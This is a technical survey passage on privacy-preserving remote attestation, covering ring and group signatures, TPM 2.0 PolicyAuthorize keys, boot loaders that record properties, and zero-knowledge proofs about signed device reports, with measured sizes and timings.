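Hinteregger and Haslhofer studied a real case of intersecting rings. In spring 2018, two new currencies split off from Monero, and owners could spend their old coins on both the original chain and the new ones. Each payment carried a tag that depended only on the real coin, so an observer could match payments of the same coin on different chains and know that the coin was in both rings. For payments between April and August 2018, this raised the number of inputs they could trace from 25,256 to 73,321, out of about 1.57 million. The effect was small because few people spent coins on the new chains. A verifier that chooses its own lists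 can create intersecting rings deliberately.

A minimum list size does not prevent the attack. If the owner insists on at least 20 entries, the verifier's second list can contain 10 remaining candidates and 10 configurations that it has already ruled out. Chen and colleagues suggest a negotiation in which the machine proposes a list and the verifier selects a subset, but this does not prevent the attack either, because it lets the verifier choose the entries as the attack requires.

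As with the proxy, the owner's best defence is to publish one list for every verifier, provided that enough of its entries are plausible. Monero's developers similarly fixed the ring size at 11 for everyone in October 2018, after raising the minimum in steps from 2016, so that an unusual size could not single out a user. By 2023 the mandatory size was 16, according to *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024).

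A published list has to change as new firmware comes out. If the publisher removes a single entry and a machine that used to pass then fails, the verifier knows which configuration the machine was running. Announcing removals in advance gives owners time to update first, and removing several entries at once leaves more than one possible configuration.

### Who compiles the list

Someone must publish the list, which brings back some of the trust the protocol was meant to avoid. But the publisher only has to post hashes, and both sides can inspect every entry. So unlike a corrupt certificate issuer, a corrupt publisher cannot secretly approve a compromised configuration for one owner.

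The 2008 protocol cannot use the secret list that Sadeghi and Stüble preferred as a protection against discrimination, because the verifier needs every entry to compute the keys.

Chen and colleagues mention zero-knowledge sets as another possible starting point. *zkSBOM* (2026), which applies them to lists of software components, explains that the prover publishes a short commitment to a set and can then prove whether any given element belongs to it. The proof reveals nothing else about the set, not even its size. However, the verifier has to name the element, so the method on its own hides the list and exposes the configuration, the reverse of what the 2008 protocol does.

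Agreeing on a list is also difficult if the firmware is proprietary, because a verifier cannot judge a program from its hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to judge a program without seeing its code or trusting its developer. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can attest what runs in it. There, a publicly inspectable program compiles the source code and produces a signed statement linking the hash of the source code to the hash of the compiled file. Another runs automated checks on the same source code and produces a signed statement of the results. A verifier who sees both statements knows that the compiled file came from code that produced those results. Imamura tested the auditing part on Intel SGX, with a security analyser for Python programs.

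In Imamura's design, the verifier still sees the hash of the running program, so it can tell when two machines run the same release. If the design were combined with a ring signature, the audit results could determine which hashes go on the list, and the signature could hide which of them a machine runs. The list would be only as reliable as the audits, and a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore recommends that the party relying on the results specify which audits it requires.

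### The cost of a long list

The ring signature for a list of *n* configurations consists of *n* + 1 numbers. If each number is 160 bits (20 bytes), the signature for a list of 1,000 configurations takes 1,001 × 20 = 20,020 bytes. The machine also sends the commitment and the TPM's signature, as in the 2006 protocol.

Apart from those two items, the proof that Chen and colleagues designed in 2006 takes about 800 bytes for any number of configurations. The ring signature is shorter for lists of up to about 40 entries and longer beyond that. With 256-bit numbers, which suit modern hash functions, each entry adds 32 bytes to the ring signature, and the break-even point falls to just under 30 entries. The ring signature requires less stored data, since a list entry takes 20 bytes and a property certificate takes 619.

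Twenty kilobytes is a small amount of data for a server that attests once an hour. A more serious limitation is that a shorter list of configurations makes the ring signature smaller but also makes the configuration easier to guess. A vendor with four firmware bundles needs only five numbers, but a verifier has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right bundle. The five-component device described earlier has 1,024 configurations, which makes the right one much harder to guess, provided that many of the combinations are in use.

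### Group signatures, the alternative of 2004

Sadeghi and Stüble had already suggested using group signatures to hide a configuration among others. Like a ring signature, a group signature conceals which member signed, but a manager creates the group and issues the members' keys. In Sadeghi and Stüble's design, the group's public key represents a property, and each private key represents one configuration with that property.

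1. The owner asks the issuer for the private key that belongs to the machine's configuration.
2. The issuer creates the key and seals it to that configuration.
3. To attest the property, the machine signs the verifier's nonce with this key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the group's public key.

The verifier needs one public key instead of a list, and the signature's length need not depend on the number of configurations. The issuer can add configurations and, in some schemes, exclude them. The design also uses sealing, which TPMs already support, so it does not need the missing command.

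In return, the owner gives up much of the privacy of a ring signature. The issuer learns the configuration when it creates the key. Group signature schemes also let a designated party find out which member made a signature, so that party could identify the configuration behind any attestation it saw. This may help in a dispute, but an owner who distrusts the issuer would not accept it.

The verifier also takes a greater risk, because the machine's software holds the private key in memory once the TPM has released it. An attacker who exploits a bug could copy the key and sign with it on a machine running any software, until the issuer excludes the key. In the 2008 protocol, a stolen *r* is useful only for one commitment and one nonce.

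### Proofs that grow more slowly than the list

Shorter ring signatures existed in 2008, including some whose length did not depend on the number of keys. Chen and colleagues could not easily use them, because they required a different kind of key from the ones the protocol derives from a commitment. The researchers left open the problem of designing a protocol whose messages and calculations both grow more slowly than the list.

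Groth and Kohlweiss shortened the messages. Their proof starts with the same division as the 2008 protocol, which turns one commitment and a list into one derived value per entry. The prover then shows that it can write one of these values as a power of *h*. Instead of answering for every entry, it commits to the binary digits of the right entry's number. A list of 1,000 entries needs only ten digits.

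With four entries, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, the proof works roughly as follows. Suppose the right entry is 10.

1. The prover commits to the digits 1 and 0 and to two random masks, *a* and *b*. It also sends some correction terms, whose purpose appears in the last step.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge *x*.
3. The prover answers each digit with digit × *x* + mask, which gives *x* + *a* for the first digit and *b* for the second. It also proves that both digits are 0 or 1.
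4. The verifier computes a weight for every entry. For each digit of the entry's number, it takes the prover's answer if the digit is 1, and *x* minus the answer if the digit is 0. It then multiplies the two.
5. The verifier raises each derived value to its weight and multiplies the results.

| Entry | Weight |
|---|---|
| 00 | −a × (x − b) |
| 01 | −a × b |
| 10 | (x + a) × (x − b) |
| 11 | (x + a) × b |

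Only the weight of entry 10 contains *x*². The correction terms cancel everything with a lower power of *x*, and the prover could prepare them in advance because they do not depend on the challenge. This leaves entry 10's value raised to the power *x*², which the prover shows is a power of *h*. The verifier sees the weights only as numbers, so it cannot tell which one contains *x*². A hash can replace the verifier's challenge, as in the other proofs.

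*An implementation of Groth-Kohlweiss one-of-N knowledge of discrete logs* (Goldberg, 2020) gives the size as four group elements and three numbers for each binary digit, plus one more number. Groth and Kohlweiss put each element and number at 32 bytes on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so doubling the list adds only 224 bytes. The sizes below are in bytes and leave out the commitment and the TPM's signature.

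| Entries | Ring signature, 160-bit numbers | Ring signature, 256-bit numbers | Groth and Kohlweiss, 256-bit curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 220 | 352 | 928 |
| 40 | 820 | 1,312 | 1,376 |
| 1,000 | 20,020 | 32,032 | 2,272 |
| 10,000 | 200,020 | 320,032 | 3,168 |

The proof relies only on the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem and, if a hash replaces the verifier's challenge, on the random oracle model. It also resists the forgery described above, because anyone who can answer enough different challenges must know how to write one of the derived values as a power of *h*.

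The amount of computation still grows with the list, since the verifier has to compute a weight for every entry. Groth and Kohlweiss reduce this work for membership proofs to about two multiplications per entry, or 2,000 for a list of 1,000, which a server can do in well under a second. Some constant-size proofs need fewer than a dozen group elements, but they depend on stronger and less familiar assumptions, and at 1,000 entries they would save a machine less than two kilobytes.

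## Recording properties at boot and locking keys to approved configurations

The protocols that Chen and colleagues published in 2006 and 2008 both need a command that TPMs lack. Two other designs hide the configuration using functions TPMs already have. One changes what the machine records when it starts, so that an ordinary quote contains properties instead of file hashes. The other uses a signing key that the TPM will operate only while the machine is in an approved state, so a signature made with that key is evidence that the machine was in such a state.

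### A boot loader that records properties

A boot loader normally records the hash of the operating system's kernel. Kühn, Selhorst and Stüble (2007), in *Realizing property-based attestation and sealing with commonly available hard- and software*, had the boot loader translate hashes into properties. It checks a property certificate and records a value that stands for the property, such as the issuer's public key.

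1. The built-in firmware hashes the boot loader, records the hash in one register and starts the boot loader.
2. The boot loader reads the kernel and its property certificate, and hashes the kernel.
3. It checks the issuer's signature and confirms that the certificate is for this hash.
4. It extends a second register with the value for the property.
5. It starts the kernel.

Suppose an issuer reserves one signing key for kernels that provide memory isolation, and *k* is the hash of the corresponding public key. Releases 7 and 8 of a kernel have different hashes, but if both have certificates signed with that key, the second register ends up holding H(0 ‖ *k*) whichever one boots. The verifier requests a quote over both registers and compares the first with the known value for the boot loader and the second with H(0 ‖ *k*). It cannot tell from these values which release is running.

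If an issuer certifies several properties with one key, the boot loader must also record the property's name. Otherwise, a certificate for a minor property would produce the same recorded value as a certificate for an important one.

The number of records can also reveal the release, because every extension changes the register. If release 7 loads three certified files and release 8 loads four, the final values differ even though each record is the same *k*. The boot loader can avoid this by checking all the files first and recording *k* once.

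### What the verifier has to trust the boot loader to do

The verifier still identifies the boot loader, and the firmware that runs before it, by hash. It relies on the boot loader to hash the right file, check the certificate correctly and start the same file it checked. The verifier needs fewer reference values, provided that boot loaders change less often than the software they load.

The boot loader also has to record its failures, because any running software can extend the register and *k* is not secret. If the boot loader finds no certificate and leaves the second register at zero, a malicious kernel can itself extend the register with *k*, and the quote will show H(0 ‖ *k*) as if the kernel had a certificate. To prevent this, the boot loader can refuse to start the kernel, or first extend the register with an error value, which the kernel cannot remove.

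Ordinary PCs already record something similar. The boot log in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* has entries named "EFI Variable Authority" in register 7. Under Secure Boot, a PC feature that blocks boot programs without an accepted signature, these entries identify the certificate or key that approved each program. A quote over register 7 alone shows who signed the programs without giving their hashes. However, vendors sign flawed and corrected releases with the same key, so this record shows a program's origin rather than a property. The programs' hashes go into register 4, and a verifier that also obtains that register can compare it with known releases.

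### Locking a key with PolicyAuthorize

TPM 2.0 can attach a policy, a set of conditions for use, to a key. The TPM stores the policy as a single hash, the policy digest, when it creates the key. To use the key, the host opens a session and runs one or more policy commands. The session has its own digest, which starts at zero, and each successful command extends it much as a measurement extends a register. The TPM lets the host use the key only if the session's digest equals the key's policy digest.

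One of these commands, PolicyPCR, extends the session's digest with the current contents of chosen registers:

p = H(0 ‖ PolicyPCR ‖ list of registers ‖ H(register values))

A key with policy digest *p* works in one configuration only, so a firmware update makes it useless. The command PolicyAuthorize removes this restriction. If an authority has signed *p*, the command replaces it with a value that depends on the authority instead of the registers:

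q = H(H(0 ‖ PolicyAuthorize ‖ name of the authority's key) ‖ label)

A key's name is a hash of its public description. The label is optional data that the signer can include, according to the tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_policyauthorize(1)*. An authority could put a property in the label, such as "rollback protection", and so use one signing key for several properties. Releases 7 and 8 give different values of *p*, but both lead to the same *q* once the authority has signed those values.

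Setting up the key takes three steps, of which only the last recurs with each release.

1. The TPM creates a signing key with policy digest *q*. The private half cannot leave the chip.
2. The TPM signs a statement that it created this key, using another key that the manufacturer vouches for. The statement covers the policy digest and the key's other settings.
3. For each release it approves, the authority calculates the expected register values, computes *p* and signs a hash of *p* and the label.

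An attestation then runs as follows.

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The host opens a session and runs PolicyPCR. The TPM reads its own registers and extends the session's digest to *p*.
3. The host submits the authority's signature to the TPM. If it is valid, the TPM returns a ticket, a code that only this TPM can produce, which lets the host reuse the result of the check.
4. The host runs PolicyAuthorize. The TPM confirms that the session's digest is *p* and that the ticket is genuine, then resets the digest to zero and extends it to *q*.
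5. The host asks for a signature on the nonce. The TPM compares *q* with the key's policy digest and signs.
6. The verifier checks the signature.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014) includes reference code for both checks that PolicyAuthorize makes. On a machine with unapproved firmware, the registers produce a value of *p* that the authority never signed, so the host has no ticket for it. The host cannot substitute other register values because the TPM reads the registers itself.

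Whoever accepts the key has to inspect all its settings, because TPM 2.0 allows keys that work with a password instead of a policy, and such a key would sign in any configuration.

### What the verifier sees

During the attestation, the verifier receives a signature on its own nonce, but not the register values, *p*, the event log or the authority's approval. The signature also lacks the clock, restart counts and firmware version that a TPM 2.0 quote contains. If the verifier has the key's full description, it can recompute *q* and confirm which authority and label the policy specifies. A valid signature shows that the device was in some configuration that this authority had approved.

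However, the verifier can recognise the device by its key. It can't narrow down the configuration by choosing one list after another, because the key fixes the authority and label in advance. Each further key the device creates for another authority or label lets the verifier ask one more yes-or-no question.

The key has to sign data from outside the TPM, so a dishonest host running an approved release could have it sign a forged quote. Verifiers should therefore accept the key's signatures only on nonces.

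### Oblivious remote attestation

Two related projects tested locked keys on cloud software running in containers, which are isolated packages of programs. Each container has its own TPM, usually a virtual one. A central orchestrator starts the containers and decides what they should run, and the containers then check one another.

*CloudVaults* (Larsen, Debes and Giannetsos) locks each key to fixed register values. After every update, the container must create a new key, which the orchestrator must check and distribute. If each of 1,000 containers verifies all the others, updating them all requires 1,000 new keys and 999,000 deliveries. Some accelerators derive keys from firmware hashes, so a firmware update also changes their keys.

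*BLINDTRUST* (Debes, Giannetsos and Krontiris, 2021) solved this problem with PolicyAuthorize and called the result oblivious remote attestation. When a container is updated, the orchestrator sends it a newly signed policy, and the other containers keep the public key they already have. The orchestrator has to be online to enrol a container or approve a new configuration, but not during an attestation. It knows every container's configuration, so the design hides configurations only from the other containers. An authority that published its approvals for anyone to download would not need to know which device ran which release.

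The fixed version also hides less from a verifier. Its policy digest is *p*, so anyone with the key's full description can calculate *p* for each known release and see which one matches. The orchestrator should therefore distribute only the bare public key. Even then, every verifier can tell from a new key that the configuration has changed.

Both groups measured their protocols on software TPMs and on separate hardware chips. The average times below are in milliseconds and exclude network delay.

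| Operation | Software TPM | Hardware TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quote (Larsen and colleagues) | 8.91 | 416.84 |
| Signature with a key locked to fixed values (Larsen and colleagues) | 11.72 | 417.44 |
| Creating a key locked to fixed values (Larsen and colleagues) | 13.3 | 734.89 |
| Signature with a PolicyAuthorize key (Debes and colleagues) | 9.84 | 386.68 |
| Creating a PolicyAuthorize key (Debes and colleagues) | 96.20 | 543.23 |
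| Measuring a file and checking a new approval (Debes and colleagues) | 9.63 | 392.58 |

On the hardware chip used by Larsen and colleagues, hiding the configuration took practically no longer than an ordinary quote. Recreating a parent key took more than half the time in both cases. A device could avoid this step by storing the attestation key permanently in the TPM, as Debes and colleagues did. Of their total of 387 milliseconds, signing took about 130 and each policy command took about 60 to 70. Their test covered one ordinary register and one memory slot that behaves like a register. Each additional slot would need its own policy command, which would add about 62 milliseconds, while a single PolicyPCR command can cover several ordinary registers.

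### Changes after the measurement

Neither a quote nor a locked key reveals whether an attacker has altered a program after it was measured. Larsen and colleagues calculated how long such an attacker could go unnoticed if a machine continuously measured its files, created a new key and attested. The limit was 293 milliseconds with a software TPM and a fifth of the processor's time, and about 2.3 seconds with the hardware TPM, counting only the chip's own operations.

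Debes and colleagues also remeasure files while a container runs. A trusted agent inside the container hashes the file and turns the hash into a code, using a secret it shares with the orchestrator. The container's ordinary software then extends a register with the code. An attacker who has altered the file may know the original's hash, but cannot compute the code without the secret.

This protection has a gap. The code does not include a nonce, so an unchanged file gives the same code every time. An attacker who already controls the ordinary software could save the code from one measurement, alter the file and submit the saved code at the next measurement. Both the register and the TPM's signed record of the extension would then look correct to the orchestrator. Including a fresh nonce from the orchestrator in each code would close the gap.

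### Property-based sealing

Property-based sealing ties data to a property instead of exact hashes, which meets Sadeghi and Stüble's availability requirement. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Sealing*, noted that most of the policy debate had been about remote attestation, although critics such as Ross Anderson had also objected to sealing.

Both designs in this section let a machine open sealed data after an update. With a boot loader that records properties, the owner seals the data to the register value H(0 ‖ *k*), and any certified release can open it. With PolicyAuthorize, the owner seals the data under the policy digest *q*. After an update from release 7 to release 8, the machine presents the authority's approval of release 8 to open the data. The digest used to create the object does not change when the registers do, according to the tpm2-tools manual.

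Pohlmann notes in lecture slides on the earlier TPM generation that sealing works only with storage keys that cannot migrate, so a second computer could not open the sealed data even if it had the same property.

Sealing data to a property rather than a hash also exposes the owner to a new risk, because the property's issuer can approve more software at any time. Data sealed to one hash opens only for that exact software. A corrupt issuer with access to the machine could certify a program that copies the data. Owners who seal data for their own use can avoid this risk by acting as the issuer themselves.

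### Signed boot policies in Linux

Linux systems can use signed policies to unlock encrypted disks, but the 2022 blog post *Brave New Trusted Boot World* describes an obstacle on typical distributions of the time. Each machine generated its own initrd, the small initial file system that obtains the key for the main disk, whenever it received a new kernel. The initrd was unsigned, and a vendor could not predict its hash.

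The vendor can build the kernel and initrd into one file and ship it to every machine. The vendor can then calculate the resulting register value before release, sign it and include the signature in the update. The disk key's policy names the vendor's signing key, so the owner doesn't have to enrol the disk again after each update.

The choice of registers matters. *Measured Boot, Secure Attestation & co, with systemd* (Poettering, 2024) lists what systemd, the software that manages start-up on most Linux distributions, adds to the firmware's measurements, including the machine's ID, file-system IDs and the phases of the boot. A vendor cannot approve the value of a register in advance if it includes the machine ID, which is different on every machine. The boot phases are more useful because a policy can approve only the early phase. The TPM then stops releasing the disk key once that phase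 ends, even to an attacker who later takes over the system. An attestation key cannot be protected this way if the device has to keep answering verifiers after start-up.

Poettering also points out that every register already has an assigned use, so he sets up small slots of TPM memory that behave like registers. A boot loader that records properties could use one of these slots. The owner must not be able to erase the record by deleting and recreating the slot. Debes and colleagues prevent this with a policy that lets only the orchestrator authorise deletion of their slots.

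### Choosing between the two designs

Neither design requires a change to the TPM, although PolicyAuthorize exists only in TPM 2.0. The boot loader design needs new software on every machine, and the verifier has to keep reference values for each boot loader it accepts. With a locked key, the TPM itself checks the configuration, so the verifier needs no reference values. Instead, the authority has to predict the register values for everything the policy covers, including any firmware that runs before the boot loader.

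A boot loader can check files one at a time, so it can use component certificates. PolicyPCR checks final register values, so an authority might have to sign every combination of components. This is tedious but takes little computation, since each approval is just a signature on a hash. The authority still has to decide whether each combination is safe.

Recording properties at boot also makes it easier to support verifiers that trust different issuers. The boot loader can record each issuer whose certificate it finds, and each verifier can look for one it accepts, although the combination of issuers may help identify the release. A locked key is tied to its authority when it is created, so the device must create another key for a verifier that trusts a different authority.

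A flaw in the boot loader's certificate check could let uncertified software pass on every machine with that boot loader. The verifier can respond by rejecting the boot loader's hash. In either design, anyone who stole the signing key of an issuer or authority could make any software look approved, and the verifier could not detect this from a quote or a signed nonce. The verifier would then have to stop accepting *k* or every device key whose policy names the stolen key.

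Even an approval given in good faith can be misused later, because devices keep their copies of it. If researchers find a flaw in release 7, an owner who still has the release and its certificate or signed policy can reinstall it and pass the check. Later work on boot loaders that record properties added protection against this rollback.

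## Proving a property from an ordinary signed report

A verification proxy can use an ordinary quote, but the proxy sees the measurements. Designs without a proxy each need something extra from the device: a new command, a boot loader that records properties, or a key with a policy. An accelerator may provide only a signed report of its measurements. Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out in 2004 that a zero-knowledge proof could start from such a report. The security chip signs an ordinary quote, the issuer signs an ordinary property certificate, and the host proves that it has both and that they refer to the same configuration.

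### The full statement

The host proves that it knows a report, a signature on that report and a property certificate that meet five conditions:

1. The signature on the report is valid under the device's public key.
2. The report contains the verifier's nonce.
3. The issuer's signature on the certificate is valid.
4. The certificate is for property P.
5. The certificate and the report contain the same configuration.

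If someone publishes a list of approved configurations instead of certificates, a single condition replaces the last three: the configuration in the report is on the list for property P.

| Value | Public or secret |
|---|---|
| Verifier's nonce | Public |
| Property P | Public |
| Issuer's public key, or a short value that represents the list | Public |
| Device's public key | Public or secret, as the designer chooses |
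| Report, including the configuration | Secret |
| Device's signature on the report | Secret |
| Property certificate, or position on the list | Secret |

The device's signature has to stay secret along with the report. Otherwise, a verifier could construct the report that each known firmware release would produce and test the signature against each one to identify the firmware. Keeping the whole report secret also hides the clock and restart counts in a TPM 2.0 quote.

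Extra conditions can adapt the statement to other uses. Sadeghi and Stüble, for example, extend it to sealing. The TPM certifies an encryption key that works only in the host's current configuration, and the host proves that this configuration has a certificate for P. A sender can then encrypt data with the key without learning the configuration.

In an earlier proposal by Kursawe and Stüble, the TPM signs a copy of the configuration encrypted for a trusted third party. A court could have the copy decrypted in a dispute, but the verifier could not check the property at the time of the attestation. A general proof of the property could also show that the encrypted copy contains the configuration in the report. The verifier could then check the property immediately, and a named arbiter could decrypt the copy later.

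### Why the proof was too large in 2004

Sadeghi and Stüble relied on a result by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. It shows that if a computer can efficiently check a statement when given the secret values, the statement can be proved without revealing those values. This includes the statement that a signature is valid. A straightforward proof of this kind has a part for every step of the check.

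Checking an RSA signature with the common exponent 65,537 takes 17 multiplications of 2,048-bit numbers. Each multiplication involves 2,048², or about 4.2 million, products of single bits when done by the schoolbook method. If the host committed to every product with a 204-byte commitment, the length that Chen and colleagues used, checking one signature would need roughly 14.5 gigabytes. Sadeghi and Stüble therefore suggested using techniques like those of direct anonymous attestation, and the 2006 protocol did so by giving the issuer a special kind of signature.

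Two developments have since made the general approach practical. First, proof programs now express a check as constraints, which are equations between large numbers, so one multiplication modulo a large prime takes one constraint instead of thousands of steps on bits. Second, a proof no longer needs a separate part for each constraint.

Polynomials make this possible. Suppose a check has three constraints. The host subtracts the right side of each from the left and finds a polynomial E(x) that takes these three differences as its values at x = 1, 2 and 3. If every constraint holds, all three values are zero, and E must be a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3):

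E(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) × Q(x)

The host commits to E and Q, and the verifier tests the equation at one random x. At x = 10, the first part is 9 × 8 × 7 = 504, so E(10) must equal 504 × Q(10). If any constraint fails, the two sides are different polynomials, and they can agree at no more points than their degree. A check with a million constraints gives polynomials of degree in the low millions, while the verifier picks x from roughly 2^250 numbers, so a false proof has practically no chance of passing. Real systems also prove that E comes from the constraints, and add random masks to hide the secret values.

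Proofs that stay short in this way are called SNARKs, for succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. Groth16, one of the most compact, produces proofs under a kilobyte no matter how many constraints the check has.

### Covering a long list with a hash tree

With a ring signature, the verifier has to process every entry on the list. A hash tree avoids this. The publisher hashes each approved configuration, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one value, the root, remains.

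A list of 1,000 entries, padded to 1,024 (2^10), gives a tree with ten levels. The host needs a path of ten neighbouring hashes, one per level, which takes up 320 bytes with a 256-bit hash function. It hashes its own entry with the first neighbour, hashes the result with the second, and so on up the tree. The tenth result must equal the root. The zero-knowledge proof keeps the path secret because it would reveal the entry's position, and the verifier needs only the root. Doubling the list adds one hash to the path, so a list of a million entries needs twenty.

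Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, in *From Interaction to Independence*, measured proofs of this kind for a 2024 system they call zRA. The manufacturer calculates in advance how a healthy device would answer a series of future challenges, and builds a tree in which each entry is a hash of a device's public key, a challenge and the correct answer. It then publishes one challenge at a time for all devices, and each device makes a Groth16 proof that it knows an answer belonging to the tree.

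The tree uses Poseidon, a hash function that needs few constraints. A tree with ten levels takes 2,691 constraints and one with forty takes 9,981, so each level adds 243. The proof is about 805 bytes at both depths. On a laptop with an Intel Core i5-12500H processor, generating the proof took 0.52 seconds for ten levels and 0.77 seconds for forty, including the time to prepare the secret values. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a very small computer, it took about 20 seconds for ten levels and 26 for forty.

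These figures cover the list but not the device's signature, because a zRA device signs the finished proof instead of proving anything about a signature. They are still useful for accelerators because the publisher chooses the tree's hash function. It can use Poseidon even if the device's report uses a hash function that is slower to prove, such as SHA-256, which needs tens of thousands of constraints per block.

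zRA itself hides less than property-based attestation requires. The device's public key is visible, and so is the root. The manufacturer publishes a new root after a software update, so a root that covers only one release tells the verifier which release the device runs. A publisher who wants to hide the release has to put several in the same tree. Every verifier should also see the same root, for the same reason that every verifier should see the same list in a ring signature.

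A tree also lets property-based attestation work with public logs of certificates. If the log's operator arranges the certificates in a tree, the host can prove that its certificate is in the log without revealing which one it is.

### Showing or hiding the device

If the verifier is allowed to know which device is attesting, the device's public key is a public value, and the verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate for it in the ordinary way, outside the proof. This takes less computation than checking the certificate inside the proof.

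To hide which device signed the report, the host keeps the device's public key secret and also proves that the manufacturer has certified that key. The verifier then learns only that some genuine device made the report. Each certificate between the manufacturer's main key and the device's key adds a signature check to the proof. Sadeghi and Stüble suggested instead that the TPM use its attestation key as an anonymous key for one session, with either a pseudonym from a certification authority or direct anonymous attestation.

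Between these extremes, the host could show a tag computed by hashing the device's public key with the verifier's name, and prove that it computed the tag correctly. A verifier would recognise a returning device, but two verifiers could not tell from their tags alone that they had seen the same device. The manufacturer, or anyone else with a list of device public keys, could recompute the tags and identify the device, so a stronger version needs a secret number for each device.

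If a device derives its signing key from a firmware hash, revealing the key would also reveal each firmware update, and the key's certificate may contain the hash itself. The host should therefore show only a permanent identity key and keep the firmware-dependent key and its certificate secret.

### Unmodified signatures on identity documents

Developers of digital identity documents have dealt with nearly the same problem. A phone may hold a driving licence that a government has signed with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme, and the phone's owner may want to prove their age without showing the licence. Camenisch-Lysyanskaya signatures would make this easy, but governments would have to issue new documents.

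Frigo and shelat (2025), in *ZK Credentials from ECDSA*, argued that designers can't ignore the work already done on standard document formats. Their system, Longfellow, proves statements about existing ECDSA-signed documents. They aimed for a prover with about a megabyte of code and data and less than half a gigabyte of working memory. They accepted a longer proof to get this, because the verifier is typically a website with plenty of computing power.

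eid-privacy's *Longfellow*, a page on a website that compares privacy technologies for electronic identity, gives the proving time for an ECDSA signature alone as about 60 milliseconds. A full proof for an ISO mobile document, the format of such licences, takes about 1.17 seconds to make and 0.68 seconds to check on a Pixel 6 phone, and is about 300 kilobytes long. A W3C mailing-list message from Kendal, apparently quoting Longfellow's developers, puts earlier attempts to prove statements about existing credentials with general-purpose systems at minutes.

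The licence proof is structured much like an attestation. It covers a government's signature on the licence and the phone's signature on fresh data from the verifier. An attestation with a visible device key would cover the issuer's signature on the property certificate and the device's signature on a report containing the nonce. With a hash tree, it would cover one signature and a path through the tree. A property proof for a device that signs the same way might therefore take around a second, though report formats differ and someone would have to write and test the new constraints.

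The signature type is the main obstacle to using the licence results directly. Longfellow's timings are for ECDSA on the P-256 curve with SHA-256, a combination that many TPMs also support, but Nvidia's H100 signs its reports on the larger P-384 curve with SHA-384. P-384 needs different arithmetic and longer numbers, so its proofs would be slower, though how much slower depends on the implementation.

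Crescent, another system for existing credentials, saves time by doing much of the work once for each credential. eid-privacy (2025) reports that this preparation takes 20 seconds and 593 megabytes for one common credential format, and 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes for a mobile driving licence, on an Intel Xeon W-2133 workstation processor. An accelerator's owner could also prepare the part of the proof about the property certificate in advance, since the certificate changes only with the firmware. The part about the device's signature on the nonce could not be prepared in advance, because that signature is new each time.

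### Proofs about confidential-computing reports

Other developers have generated proofs that real attestation reports pass verification. Most of these reports are quotes from Intel's SGX or its successor for virtual machines, TDX. Many developers use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated processor that produces a proof that it ran a program correctly. They can compile an ordinary quote-checking program for it instead of writing the constraints by hand. However, the proof must then cover every instruction the simulated processor executes.

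*Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation*, a post on a forum run by the blockchain research company Flashbots, describes such a proof in RISC Zero's virtual machine. The proof took eight hours on a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor without a GPU. That time is for one unoptimised program, and GPUs or built-in support for elliptic-curve arithmetic should reduce it considerably.

| Work | What the proof covers | Hardware | Proving time | Signature and hash |
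|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longfellow, from eid-privacy | Mobile identity document | Pixel 6 phone | 1.17 seconds | ECDSA P-256, SHA-256 |
| zRA, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh | Membership of a hash tree | Laptop, Core i5-12500H | 0.52–0.77 seconds | No signature, Poseidon |
| zRA, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh | Membership of a hash tree | Raspberry Pi Zero 2W | 20–26 seconds | No signature, Poseidon |
| *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* | Intel SGX quote | 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 | 8 hours | ECDSA P-256, SHA-256 |

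None of these timings is for P-384 signatures.

Most proofs of Intel quotes also serve a purpose other than privacy. Automata, a company that supplies attestation software for blockchains, offers proofs made with virtual machines from RISC Zero, Succinct and Brevis because a blockchain can check them more cheaply than the quote itself. After the check, Automata's contract returns the body of the quote, which contains the measurements. reliqlabs' *zkDCAP* similarly lets a blockchain accept a Groth16 proof that a TDX quote is valid instead of repeating the whole check.

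*Trustless Attestation Verification With Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by Lu and Sun, describes a TikTok project with a different aim. A cloud provider's attestation service checks reports for its customers, who normally have to trust the result. In this project, the service attaches a proof that it performed the check correctly. The same idea would stop a verification proxy from misreporting the measurements, although the proxy would still see them.

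A developer can adapt a quote-checking program for property-based attestation with a fairly small change. The program stops publishing the quote and also runs the check against the hash tree, so its public output contains only the nonce, the property and the root. The developer also has to confirm that the proof system hides its secret inputs, because a system built for short proofs may not be zero-knowledge.

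*ZEKRO* (2023) offers a "zero-knowledge proof of integrity conformance", but it proves nothing about an ordinary signed report. Debes (2022) explains in *Convincing Without Revealing* that ZEKRO works by locking a TPM key to approved configurations. It adds time-limited permissions to the locked-key designs of the previous section.

*ZEKRA*, by Debes, Dushku and colleagues, uses a general-purpose proof to show that a program followed a permitted path through its own code. This could reveal some attacks that happen after the program starts. Checking a proof takes about 2 milliseconds, according to Debes, but the device needs a trusted component to record the program's path.

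### Mistakes in the statement

A valid proof guarantees only the conditions that the developer wrote into the proof program. For example, a program that checks TPM reports must check for the fixed label at the start of each report. As Debes notes, a TPM's attestation key will not sign outside data that looks like the TPM's own reports. The TPM identifies such data by this label. If the program doesn't check for the label, a host can write a false report with different first bytes, have the TPM sign it as ordinary data, and prove that it has a signed report of an approved configuration.

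A verifier also has to know which checks happened outside the proof. The reliqlabs code has a full program that performs all ten steps of quote verification and a lighter one that performs only steps four to ten and takes the results of the first three as given. Anyone relying on a proof from the lighter program has to confirm those results first.

Missing constraints are harder to notice. At each level of a hash tree, the host's value *v* and its neighbour *s* have to enter the hash in the right order. Developers can arrange this with a secret digit *b*:

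left = v + b × (s − v)

right = s + b × (v − s)

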